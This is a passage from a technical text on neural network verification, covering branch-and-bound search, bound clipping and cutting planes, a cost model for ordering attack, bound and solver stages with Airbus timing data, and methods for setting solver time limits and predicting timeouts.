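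These solvers also use branch and bound. They first let δ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on a then cross at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), where both equal u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line from CROWN. So the solver starts from the same relaxation, with a limit of 3 on the small network, and reaches 2 once both δs are 0 or 1. Here too, loose values of l and u weaken the starting relaxation.

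The encoding is a good choice when the network is small and the intermediate bounds are tight. α,β-CROWN takes l and u from α-CROWN when it uses this encoding, according to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues. On large networks, even the relaxed problem becomes too slow to solve thousands of times. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) timed Gurobi on the linear programs that arise during branch and bound, stopping it after ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while their GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds and reached similar accuracy.

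### What passes from stage to stage

Intermediate bounds are the most valuable results a fast prover passes to the complete search, because they take a lot of computation. Every hidden neuron requires solving two bounding problems, one for l and one for u, while the property may need only one. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends, as is common among verifiers, using fast propagation for the hidden neurons and a relaxation that takes more computation for the output. The intermediate bounds remain correct for every subproblem, since each subproblem covers only part of X. Most branch-and-bound verifiers compute these bounds once and reuse them, even though a split would often allow tighter ones.

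These bounds show which neurons are stable, and a stable neuron needs no split and no δ. If the fast stage shows that 260 of an ACAS Xu network's 300 ReLUs are stable on X, the complete solver has at most 2⁴⁰ patterns to check instead of 2³⁰⁰. So an incomplete proof that ends in "unknown" is rarely wasted, provided the next solver can import its results.

The margin M from a failed attack helps with pruning only if the solver is searching for the exact minimum margin. Such a solver can discard every subproblem whose lower bound is greater than M. A solver that only needs a verdict can already discard every subproblem whose lower bound is greater than 0, and since a failed attack has M > 0, M allows no additional pruning. The input that produced M is still a sensible starting point for later attacks.

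If the search is unfinished, the worst bound among its open subproblems still holds for all of X. This bound is usually better than the initial one, so it may prove a weaker property even if the original stays unknown. Wang and colleagues use branch and bound this way, stopping it early as an incomplete method.

### Recent improvements to the search

The running time of a search is roughly the number of subproblems times the time it takes to bound each one. Several recent methods take longer on each subproblem in order to have fewer of them, but this doesn't always make the search faster.

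Clip-and-Verify makes further use of bounds that failed. In the small network, the first linear bound was y ≤ x₁ + 2. It doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5 on the whole box, but it does prove it wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5. Only the inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 remain open, so the verifier can clip the box to that range. There z₁ and z₂ both lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

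One round of clipping therefore proves t = 2.5 without a split. This is the faster version, "relaxed clipping", which shrinks the box and then recalculates the ranges of hidden neurons from linear formulas the verifier has already stored. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, recalculating takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem and a full new propagation takes 10 seconds. "Complete clipping" uses the linear constraints to tighten individual neurons' bounds directly, which is more precise but slower.

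On a benchmark about the stability of neural network controllers, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but cut the running time only from 115 to 84 seconds. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks for database indexing and similar tasks, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but increased the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping reduced it to 1,194 seconds. The case for complete clipping, which takes more computation, is strongest on very long searches. In one test, the task was to prove that a quadrotor controller was stable over an enlarged region of states. Only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours.

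Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, reuse the results of subproblems that the search has already proved. Their method, BICCOS, expresses each such result as a linear inequality, called a cutting plane or cut, and adds it to all the other subproblems. If the property holds whenever neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, a counterexample must have at least one of them active, so δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. In general, if a proved subproblem has a set P of active neurons and a set N of inactive ones, the cut is

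(sum of δᵢ over P) − (sum of δᵢ over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Only the combination that the search has already proved breaks this inequality.

Cuts that involve fewer neurons exclude more cases. In the small network, the fourth row of the table above proved the case with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, which gives δ₁ − δ₂ ≤ 0. But neuron 1's state doesn't matter here, because with neuron 2 inactive, y = ReLU(z₁), which never exceeds 2. Dropping neuron 1 gives the stronger cut δ₂ ≥ 1. BICCOS shortens its cuts this way, using scores to decide which neurons to drop. It also builds many shallow search trees before the main search, only to collect cuts. An earlier method took its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, but on large networks the solver may not produce any before the time limit.

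Clipping and cuts complement each other. Zhou and colleagues tested both on the same hardware, and the table gives the number of queries proved. The last column gives the largest number that any verifier could prove on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN alone | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
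| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet (2024) | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The gains are real but modest, and on CIFAR-100 more than a fifth of the possible proofs are still missing.

Another way to save time is to change the order in which the search visits subproblems. Many implementations take them first come, first served. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, first visit those that look most likely to contain a counterexample. They score an open subproblem by

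λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p/p_min,

where depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs, p is the subproblem's negative bound, p_min is a reference value that scales it, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A bound far below zero is suspicious, and more so after many splits, when little relaxation remains to explain it. Their tool, ABONN, combines this score with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique that also sends some effort to branches it has rarely visited. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use the same idea in a tool called Oliva. One variant always takes the highest-scoring subproblem, and the other adds randomness that fades over time.

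Oliva's largest speed-ups were 25-fold on MNIST digits and 80-fold on CIFAR-10. It did best on queries that turned out to be false, as one would expect, since the solver has to close every subproblem when the property is true, and the order in which it takes them saves little or nothing. In a pipeline that begins with a strong attack, the benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the attack settles many of the false queries before the search begins.

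The choice of neuron to split also affects the size of the search. BaBSR, a common rule, uses little computation to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the standard in α,β-CROWN, takes BaBSR's best candidates and computes the bounds each split would produce. Davis and colleagues look one split further ahead, but only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects everything below it. In Marabou, a complete solver that runs on ordinary processors, they score a split by ab/(a + b + 1), where a and b are the numbers of neurons that become stable in the two halves. A split that stabilises five neurons on each side scores about 2.3, while one that stabilises nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8, because its harder half has barely improved.

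Lookahead can also find neurons that are active in both halves of a trial split, and so active in the whole subproblem, whichever split the solver finally makes. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they consider it unsound because tighter inputs can produce looser bounds. But a looser bound is still correct, so keeping the tighter of the old and new bounds would seem to solve the problem.

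Lookahead's best result was on one set of queries, where it raised the number that Marabou solved from 30 to 47. Changing one depth setting from five to four or six reduced that count to 36, and on some MNIST networks lookahead solved slightly fewer queries than the existing rules. In α,β-CROWN, it solved one more query on each of two networks and the same number on the others. Davis and colleagues report average speed-ups of 15 to 24% there, although the average times they list imply 8 to 22%. The overhead isn't worthwhile on easy queries. Lookahead increased the time for one of these from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, though it cut the time for a hard query from 538 seconds to 66. It therefore suits a pipeline that removes the easy queries first.

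### Network size and difficulty

Kaulen and colleagues list networks in the 2025 competition ranging from logic-puzzle networks with about 100 parameters to VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs and 138 million parameters. Verifiers may not be able to handle every query about a network as large as VGG16. Some of the VGG16 queries let a single pixel vary and others let every pixel vary, and far more neurons stay stable when only one pixel varies.

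Parameter count mainly determines how long one bound takes to compute. The number of bounds depends on how many neurons are unstable on X, how they interact, and how close the property is to failing. An ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 parameters, but its queries cover wide ranges of flight situations. Clip-and-Verify reports 7.15 million subproblems for α,β-CROWN without clipping on this benchmark. α,β-CROWN still proved 138 queries in 281 seconds in total, because each bound on such a small network takes so little time to compute.

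Architecture and training also affect how much a solver can prove. The competition's two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. With clipping, α,β-CROWN proved 61% of the transformer queries, compared with 89% of the possible proofs on Tiny ImageNet, whose network has 3.6 million parameters. Part of this gap exists because the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the queries that a simple CROWN-like method could prove. On two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different training methods, β-CROWN left 4.5% of the images undecided for one and 11% for the other.

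Before starting a long search, it is therefore more useful to count the neurons still unstable after the fast bounds, and to compare L with M, than to look at the network's size.

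## Choosing the order of the stages

Running an attack, a fast bound computation and a complete solver in any order gives the same verdicts, but one order can take more than ten times as long as another. A simple model of running time predicts which order is fastest and whether a stage is worth running. Timings from the Airbus study provide a test of the model on real queries.

### A cost model

Suppose that N queries enter a pipeline and that each stage passes on only the queries it leaves unknown. If nᵢ queries reach stage i, which takes cᵢ seconds per query on average, the whole run takes

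n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + n₃c₃ + … seconds.

The complete solver takes by far the most computation per query, so it goes last. It is less obvious which fast stage should go first.

Let the attack refute a share a of all N queries at c_A seconds per query, and let the bound stage prove a share b at c_B seconds per query. No query can belong to both shares, since the first contains only false queries and the second only true ones. The solver therefore receives the same N(1 − a − b) queries in either order, and its time drops out of the comparison. The fast stages take, per query,

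attack first: c_A + (1 − a)c_B,

bounds first: c_B + (1 − b)c_A.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves b·c_A − a·c_B. The attack should therefore go first only if

a/c_A > b/c_B.

Each side of this exchange rule is the number of queries that a stage settles per second when it runs on the full set. The two terms in the difference are the time that each order wastes, and the better order is the one that wastes less. Running the attack first wastes b·c_A on true queries that the bounds would have proved, and running the bounds first wastes a·c_B on false queries that the attack would have refuted.

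The saving is at most the larger of these two terms, so it is less than the time one fast stage needs to run once on every query. If the solver takes most of the total time, the order of the fast stages hardly matters.

Passing bounds to the solver doesn't affect the exchange rule, because the same queries reach the solver with the same bounds in either order.

### When an extra stage pays

The test for one more restart of an attack also works for a whole stage. Suppose a new stage takes c seconds per query and settles a share s of the queries that enter it. Let d be the average time that later stages would have spent on the queries it settles. Adding the stage saves time if

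s·d > c.

It is easy to get d wrong because d is an average over only the queries that the new stage removes, and these may be much easier than the rest. A stage can remove more than half of all queries and still save almost no time if the solver would have finished those queries in milliseconds.

The same condition applies to two proof methods of different strength. The exchange rule fails for them because they largely settle the same queries. In the small network, intervals prove the property for t = 4.5, while CROWN proves it for t = 4.5 and t = 3.5. Intervals would prove nothing more after CROWN, so the only choice is whether to run them first or leave them out. If they take a tenth as long as CROWN, running them first saves time only if they prove more than a tenth of the queries.

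### The Airbus measurements

Tools commonly combine fast and complete methods, but Ducoffe and colleagues found very little published work that measures how much time this saves. They timed each stage alone and in several combinations.

The networks take 216 loads as inputs, predict 81 stresses, and have two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons each. Every load may vary by up to 5% around each of the 1,000 test points, and the allowed change in a predicted stress depends on its value at the test point. If that value is between −10 and 10, the prediction may change by at most 1; otherwise, it may change by at most 5% of the value's size. Ducoffe and colleagues call this property the "bow tie" after the shape of the limits, which have a "knot" around zero and a "wing" on either side. A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs stay within their limits.

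With these numbers, the limit drops from 1 to 0.5 when the predicted stress passes 10, and returns to 1 only at a stress of 20. The requirement is therefore strictest just outside the knot, which may partly explain why nearly all the counterexamples came from the wings.

The pipeline runs PGD, then CROWN, then a mixed-integer solver that Airbus built on Gurobi, with a limit of 300 seconds per point. Ducoffe and colleagues ran it on an Apple M2 Pro processor for two networks of the same design. One was trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 500. The arrows in the table below show how many points enter each stage.

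| Stages | 2-epoch network: points | Time (s) | 500-epoch network: points | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 1,000 | 10.7 | 1,000 | 11.5 |
| CROWN only | 1,000 | 3.3 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| Solver only | 1,000 | 267 | 1,000 | 1,091 |
| Attack, solver | 1,000 → 558 | 19.8 | 1,000 → 552 | 580 |
| CROWN, solver | 1,000 → 446 | 267 | 1,000 → 471 | 827 |
| Attack, CROWN, solver | 1,000 → 558 → 4 | 16.6 | 1,000 → 552 → 23 | 320 |

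The full pipeline was 16 times faster than the solver alone on the first network and 3.4 times faster on the second. Every run that included the solver reached a definite verdict on all 1,000 points.

Comparing the combinations shows how long the solver spends on each kind of point. In the full pipeline for the 2-epoch network, the solver took 3.9 seconds on the four points that neither the attack nor CROWN had settled. When it ran straight after the attack, it took 9.1 seconds on those four points and the 554 that CROWN can prove, so the 554 points account for about 5.2 seconds. Similar subtractions give the other entries in the next table.

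| Kind of point | 2-epoch: points | Solver time (s) | Per point (s) | 500-epoch: points | Solver time (s) | Per point (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, refuted by the attack | 442 | 260 | 0.59 | 448 | 517 | 1.15 |
| True, proved by CROWN | 554 | 5.2 | 0.009 | 529 | 261 | 0.49 |
| True, proved only by the solver | 4 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 23 | 307 | 13.3 |

These figures come from the three combined runs, so the solver-only run is an independent check on the cost model. If the solver's times add up, as the model assumes, the solver-only run should take 269 seconds on the first network and 1,085 on the second. Ducoffe and colleagues measured 267 and 1,091 seconds, both within 1% of the predictions.

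### Why CROWN saved nothing on the first network

On the 2-epoch network, CROWN followed by the solver took 267 seconds, the same time as the solver alone, even though CROWN had removed 554 of the 1,000 points.

The solver first runs its own bound propagation, based on symbolic intervals, and calls Gurobi only if those bounds leave the point undecided. On this lightly trained network, Ducoffe and colleagues found that the solver's own bounds decided all but four of the true points. CROWN therefore removed points that the solver could handle in about 0.009 seconds each, and Gurobi still had to search for a counterexample for each of the 442 false points.

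In the condition above, s·d is 0.554 × 0.009, or about 0.005 seconds per query, and CROWN's time c is 0.0033 seconds. The expected saving over 1,000 points is about 2 seconds, which is too small to notice in a run of 267 seconds.

CROWN was much more useful on the 500-epoch network. It cut the solver's run from 1,091 to 827 seconds, and running it between the attack and the solver cut the total from 580 to 320 seconds. The solver would have taken about half a second on each of the 529 points CROWN proved. The solver's own bounds are looser than CROWN's, so they probably fail to prove many of these points, which Gurobi then has to solve.

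CROWN also did slightly worse on this network, proving 96% of the true points instead of 99%. Ducoffe and colleagues report that longer training generally weakens the fast bounds, although the attack's success rate barely changed. A pipeline tuned on an early version of a network may therefore need new measurements after training ends.

The solver currently calculates its starting bounds from scratch, and Ducoffe and colleagues are looking into passing it CROWN's bounds instead.

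### Bounds before the attack

The exchange rule favours running CROWN before the attack, but none of the combinations in the table uses that order. On the 2-epoch network, CROWN proved 554 points in 3.3 seconds, or 168 per second, while the attack refuted 442 in 10.7 seconds, or 41 per second.

If CROWN ran first, it would take 3.3 seconds and leave 446 points. At 0.0107 seconds per point, the attack would take another 4.8 seconds, and the solver would take the same 3.9 seconds on the last four points. The total would be about 12 seconds instead of 16.6. This estimate assumes that the attack's average time per point stays the same.

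That assumption could be wrong in either direction. The attack may have a fixed start-up time, or it may process many points at once, so halving the number of points may not halve the time. CROWN's times are nearly proportional to the number of points. It took 1.96 seconds on 558 points, and exact proportionality would give 1.84. No comparable figure exists for the attack, but running the bounds first would still be faster as long as the attack took less than 9.4 seconds on the 446 points.

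The estimate may also be too high. Ducoffe and colleagues attack the outputs in numerical order, and one success is enough to refute a point. If the attack stops at the first success, a false point may not need all 162 attacks, while a true point always does. Running CROWN first would remove nearly all the true points, leaving mostly false points, which are faster to process.

The attack is probably the slower of the two stages here because of the number of outputs. With 20 steps per attack, a true point takes up to 3,240 gradient steps. According to *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a backward bound computation such as CROWN takes at least as much computation as a single gradient. On a classifier with a single margin to attack, the attack may well be faster than the bounds, which could reverse the order.

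The order in which the attack stage targets outputs also matters. Ducoffe found about 40% of a baseline network's outputs problematic, and attacking these first should refute false points sooner. But a fixed ranking may not be optimal, because points that survive an attack on one output may also be harder to refute by attacking the next.

On the 500-epoch network, the exchange rule again puts CROWN first, at 156 points per second against 39. Reversing the order would again save about 4.6 seconds, but the total would only fall from 320 seconds to about 316. The solver takes 307 seconds on 23 points, so improving it on those points could save far more time than reordering the fast stages.

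A tighter proof method, such as α-CROWN, could run between CROWN and the solver. The solver takes an average of 13.3 seconds per point at this stage, so a method that takes one second per point would save time if it settled more than 7.5% of them, or at least two of the 23. This assumes that the solver would have taken an average amount of time on those points. The points that a tighter relaxation settles first are likely to be the easier ones, so in practice it might need to settle three or four.

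Running the fast bounds before the attack becomes more attractive as networks improve. Ducoffe and colleagues are now training their networks to be more stable, which should leave fewer points where the property is false. Suppose CROWN proved 95% of the points on such a network, while the attack still took 0.0107 seconds per point and the solver still took 0.59 seconds per false point. Attacking all the points first would save time only if the attack refuted more than about 1.8% of them. After CROWN, the attack would run on only 5% of the points, so it would save time if it refuted more than about 0.09% of the original set.

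### The default order in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN normally starts with the attack. For control problems, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the usual sequence as PGD, then one computation of bounds without splitting, then branch and bound with further attacks on the subproblems. They treat this as a practical default and note that users can combine the components in other orders.

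MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the default settings for the MATLAB interface to the tool. PGD runs before the bound stage, with up to 100 steps from each of 64 random starts, or at most 6,400 gradient steps in total. The bound stage is on by default, and α-CROWN can adjust its slopes for up to 100 iterations. Before this adjustment begins, an optional setting removes the rival labels that plain CROWN has already ruled out. Within a single query, this works like a fast proof stage that runs before a slower one.

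In an example on the same page, the shares favour the attack. PGD finds violations for 13 of 20 images of handwritten digits, plain CROWN without branch and bound proves 4, and 3 remain undecided. With a = 0.65 and b = 0.20, the exchange rule puts the attack first unless it takes more than 3.25 times as long per image as the bounds. At Airbus, the attack took 3.24 times as long as CROWN, so at that ratio the two orders would be almost tied. Twenty images are far too few to settle such a close case, but they show how much the best order can depend on the set of queries.

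α,β-CROWN's developers also depart from the default for ACAS Xu. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces their settings from the 2023 competition. These switch off the initial bound stage, split the input box instead of the neurons, raise the number of random starts to 10,000, and change the attack order from "before" to "after". The documentation doesn't say exactly which stage the attack follows.

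Input splitting begins with plain CROWN on up to 1,000 boxes at a time. If a query is still open after 20 seconds, the solver switches to the slower α-CROWN bounds, and after 80 seconds it also starts PGD attacks within the search. Queries that finish early spend no time on these slower methods.

This fits the cost model. The input boxes for ACAS Xu are wide, so bounds on the whole box probably prove few of the queries, and b would be small for a separate stage that computes them. Most of the queries are also true, so an attack that came first would usually run all 10,000 starts without finding a counterexample.

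### Stages of increasing precision in NNV and nnenum

NNV and nnenum use several proof methods of increasing precision. Both tools compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on X. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds.

Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 competition, NNV first searched for counterexamples by sampling, then computed a relaxed approximation of the output set. If this didn't prove the property, it tried a tighter approximation, and finally an exact analysis where possible. NNV represents the sets as star sets, which consist of a centre point, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far a point may move in each direction. For some large networks, it has a separate probabilistic method, conformal prediction, which does not give a proof.

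Whether to include an approximation depends on whether s·d > c. On queries where the relaxed approximation almost always fails, s is close to zero, and running the relaxed approximation only delays the tighter one. NNV therefore chooses which analysis to run first for each benchmark, based on factors such as the size of the network and its input. On some benchmarks it starts with the exact analysis.

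nnenum works in a similar way. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists three types of zonotope, then star sets, and finally parallel case splitting on the ReLUs. A zonotope is the shape that results from applying a linear function to a box. Tools can calculate its limits with simple arithmetic, whereas star sets generally require linear programs. The star sets in nnenum use the triangle relaxation of each unstable ReLU, so they are tighter but slower. Kaulen and colleagues report that nnenum has since added preliminary support for bound propagation similar to CROWN.

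The tool nnenum uses fast approximations before splitting. It outperformed all the other entrants on ACAS Xu in the 2020 competition, sometimes by orders of magnitude, according to *nnenum*, a paper on its main optimisations. That result doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the tools also differed in their approximations, splitting and code. A direct test would run the same tool with one level removed, as Ducoffe and colleagues did with their pipeline.

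### Splitting the attack into a short and a long stage

The exchange rule treats an attack as one stage with one success rate, but later restarts succeed less often than early ones. The best order can therefore be a short attack, then the bounds, then a longer attack on the remaining queries.

For example, suppose one PGD start takes 1 millisecond and refutes 40% of the queries. Nine more starts take another 9 milliseconds and refute a further 4%. The bounds take 5 milliseconds and prove 50%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. For simplicity, each query receives either all nine extra starts or none.

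| Order | Average time per query (ms) | Queries left for the solver |
|---|---|---|
| All ten starts, then bounds | 1 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.56 × 5 = 9.2 | 6% |
| Bounds, then all ten starts | 5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.4 | 6% |
| One start, bounds, nine starts | 1 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.9 | 6% |

The third order is the fastest because it runs the stages that settle the most queries per second first. The first start settles 400 per second, the bounds 100 and the nine extra starts only about 4. NNV's opening search is a short attack like the first start, and the repeated searches inside α,β-CROWN's branch and bound correspond to the extra starts.

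*On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, by Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, instead puts formal evaluation first and uses attacks where it is not feasible. This order saves no time if the first stage is a complete solver. On Airbus's 2-epoch network, the solver would take 267 seconds and leave nothing for the attack to do. But the attack is there to provide some evidence about robustness when no proof is available. Even so, a short attack before the formal evaluation would be worth trying.

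### Measuring the shares and costs

The values of a, b, c_A and c_B aren't known in advance, but running each fast stage separately on 100 randomly chosen queries can estimate them. This trial gives the share of queries each stage settles to within about ten percentage points, along with its average time. These estimates are accurate enough to choose between stages that settle 41 and 168 queries per second. The trial also shows when the two rates are so close that the order makes little difference.

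Solver times are harder to estimate from a small sample, because a few queries can account for most of the total. On the 500-epoch network, 23 of the 1,000 points take up 96% of the pipeline's running time. A random sample of 100 points would miss all 23 about 9% of the time. Extrapolating from a sample that missed them would give an estimate of about 13 seconds for the full run, which actually takes 320 seconds.

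## Setting time limits and stopping hopeless runs

Airbus's solver reached a verdict on every point it received, but on harder networks many queries hit the time limit and end as "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) points out that these timeouts make complete verifiers incomplete in practice. Verdicts also depend on the machine, since a proof that takes 90 seconds on a fast GPU may exceed a 100-second limit on a slower one.

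### Where the time goes

Solvers often take only seconds on the queries they can finish but usually use the whole time limit on the rest. Davis and colleagues gave Marabou 1,800 seconds per query. On one network for handwritten digits, using the BaBSR splitting rule, Marabou solved 370 of 500 queries in an average of 28.3 seconds each, or about three hours in total. If the other 130 all ran to the limit, they took 65 hours and produced no verdict.

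Other solvers show the same pattern. Kaulen, König and Hoos spent 326 GPU-hours running α,β-CROWN on 11 sets of queries, with a limit of 600 seconds per query. The 1,734 unsolved queries took up to 289 of those hours, or 89%.

But verdicts don't always come early. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that correct verdicts were spread fairly evenly over a 900-second limit, so halving the limit would have lost many of them. Almost a third of the inconclusive runs ended within seconds because many of the tools rejected queries. Checking when verdicts arrive therefore helps in choosing a limit.

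### What one more verdict costs

Suppose a solver receives 1,000 queries and solves 700 of them within 60 seconds and 720 within 600 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they resemble the measurements above. Raising the limit from 60 to 600 seconds gains 20 verdicts. The 280 queries that stay unsolved each run for another 540 seconds, which adds 151,200 seconds. The 20 newly solved queries add at most 540 seconds each, or 10,800 seconds. Each extra verdict therefore takes an average of 7,560 to 8,100 seconds of additional solver time, more than two hours.

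The first 60 seconds are much more productive, yielding 700 verdicts in at most 60,000 seconds in total, or at most about 86 seconds per verdict. Averaging over the whole run hides this difference, because 720 verdicts in at most 222,000 seconds is at most about 308 seconds per verdict.

The same calculation gives a stopping rule. Let N be the number of queries and S(T) the number solved within a limit of T seconds. Raising the limit by a short time Δ costs about (N − S(T))·Δ seconds and gains S(T + Δ) − S(T) verdicts. Define

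h(T) = [S(T + Δ) − S(T)] / [(N − S(T))·Δ],

which is the chance per second that a query still open at time T gets solved. One more verdict then costs 1/h(T) seconds on average. If a verdict is worth V seconds of computing time, running an open query for one more second costs 1 and earns h(T)·V on average. It makes sense to stop when

1/h(T) > V.

In the example, 1/h averages roughly 7,800 seconds between the two limits. Someone willing to spend an hour of computing on a verdict should stop at 60 seconds, and someone willing to spend a day should continue to 600. If the total computing time is fixed, V depends on what else that time could be used for. While thousands of similar queries remain untried, starting new ones yields a verdict for every 86 seconds of computing or less, so the long runs should be left until later.

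The rule can stop too soon if h rises later. On two of the digit networks, α,β-CROWN spent its first 240 seconds on the mixed-integer encoding before turning to other methods, and such a switch may quickly solve queries that had been stuck. A safer version of the rule stops at T only if, for every later limit, the verdicts gained between T and that limit would be too few to justify the added time.

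A small trial's estimate of h is as unreliable as its estimate of solver times. Of 100 queries from the example, only about two would finish between 60 and 600 seconds.

### How people set limits in practice

Time limits often come from a total budget. Under the rules of the 2025 competition (reported by Kaulen and colleagues), whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query, and these limits may total at most six hours per benchmark. That allows six queries of an hour each or 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each.

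Several proposers simply used up the six hours:

| Benchmark | Queries | Limit per query (s) | Sum of limits (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 116 | 5.99 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 20 | 6.00 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 | 6.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 5.56 |

The 116-second limit for ACAS Xu therefore has no special connection to how hard the queries are. An "unknown" result at that limit means only that the tool did not finish within its share of the budget.

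Tools also need time to start. The organisers ran each tool on trivial networks, took its shortest time as the start-up overhead, and adjusted the limits to allow for it. The overhead ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. Without this correction, NNV would have had less than six seconds for each sentence-classifier query. Any pipeline that starts a new process for every query needs the same correction, especially if its limits are short.

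The 2025 competition rules dropped the bonus that earlier years gave for speed, and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had no such bonus either. A verdict in the last second before the timeout now scores the same as an instant one. Giving up early can't improve a tool's score, so settings that teams have tuned for the competition may waste a lot of time for a user who pays by the hour.

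Researchers choose very different time limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses α,β-CROWN to check properties of parts of networks, allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, and only 1% to 5% of queries timed out in its main experiments. *FocusBranch* (2026), which studies changes to a few pixels, allowed 1,800 seconds for most networks, where earlier work had allowed five hours. With three changed pixels, it still proved 99.8% of the candidate queries, so a longer limit could have added almost nothing. With five, it proved 86.6%, and more time might have helped. A limit that suits one perturbation size may therefore not suit another.

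### Predicting a timeout during the run

A common limit treats all queries alike, although after a minute some searches are nearly finished and others have hardly progressed. Kaulen, König and Hoos use these differences to stop individual runs early. Their method checks each run every 10 seconds, up to a limit of 600 seconds:

1. Run the solver on a set of training queries with the full limit. At every checkpoint, record a list of features that describe the query and the state of the search. At the end, record whether the solver finished.
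2. For each checkpoint, train a separate classifier to predict from the features whether a query will time out. The training data for a checkpoint also include queries that the solver had already finished, with their final features.
3. On a new query, run the solver for 10 seconds and give the current features to the classifier for that checkpoint.
4. If the classifier's score for a timeout exceeds a threshold θ, stop and return "unknown". Otherwise, run for another 10 seconds and repeat with the next classifier.

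Each classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees into a score for how strongly they point to a timeout. A threshold of 0.5 stops a run as soon as a timeout looks more likely than not, while 0.99 stops it only when the predictions of a timeout agree almost completely.

Static features, which the solver computes once, include the prediction margin (the lead of the correct label on the original input), the first bounds from the fast prover, any improved bounds, the smallest margin M that the attack found, and the number of unstable neurons. Dynamic features, which change during branch and bound, include the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the depth of the search tree, the current bounds for the whole query, and the time taken by the latest batch of subproblems.

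For the two-neuron network with t = 2.5, the prediction margin at the centre of the box is 2.5. The first lower limit L is −0.5, M is 0.5 and two neurons are unstable. After the first split, the solver has proved one of the two subproblems, but the lower limit for the whole query is still −0.5 because the other subproblem's limit has not improved.

The dynamic features were the most useful overall. For α,β-CROWN, these were mainly the number of subproblems and the current lower bound. The first bounds mattered mostly at early checkpoints, except on two digit-classification networks, where the solver used the mixed-integer encoding and the attack margin was especially important. The number of unstable neurons contributed little. Kaulen, König and Hoos suggest that this is because the solver had no time to explore anything close to the full tree.

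Predicting the actual running time was much harder. After 10 seconds, a similar model explained up to 88% of the variation in running times on the best benchmark, but on another it did worse than always guessing the average. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, concludes that precise running times for new queries seem impossible to predict, while timeouts are predictable. A timeout prediction only has to place the running time on the correct side of the limit, and it can be postponed to the next checkpoint, when more evidence is available.

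### How much time it saves

The experiments covered α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, another solver that runs branch and bound on GPUs. Five of the 11 benchmarks used correctly classified images from the first 1,000 in a test set, and the other six contained 500 queries each, generated according to the competition's rules. Not every solver supported every network, which left 27 combinations of solver and benchmark.

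With θ = 0.99, the method reduced running time by 64% on average across the 27 combinations, each weighted equally. Total running time fell by 77%, from 1,072 GPU-hours to 242, because the slowest combinations gained the most.

The next table shows how many queries α,β-CROWN solved on each benchmark. "Marabou" here refers to a benchmark, not the solver.

| Benchmark | Queries | Full limit | θ = 0.99 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | GPU-hours, full limit | GPU-hours, θ = 0.99 |
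|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 (digits) | 960 | 868 | 868 | 864 | 840 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| 8×100 (digits) | 947 | 767 | 766 | 760 | 734 | 41.3 | 17.9 |
| Conv Big (digits) | 929 | 918 | 918 | 917 | 917 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Conv Small (digits) | 980 | 979 | 969 | 969 | 967 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| ResNet 2B (CIFAR-10) | 703 | 619 | 619 | 618 | 604 | 15.2 | 4.3 |
| Marabou (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 193 | 192 | 192 | 188 | 51.7 | 2.5 |
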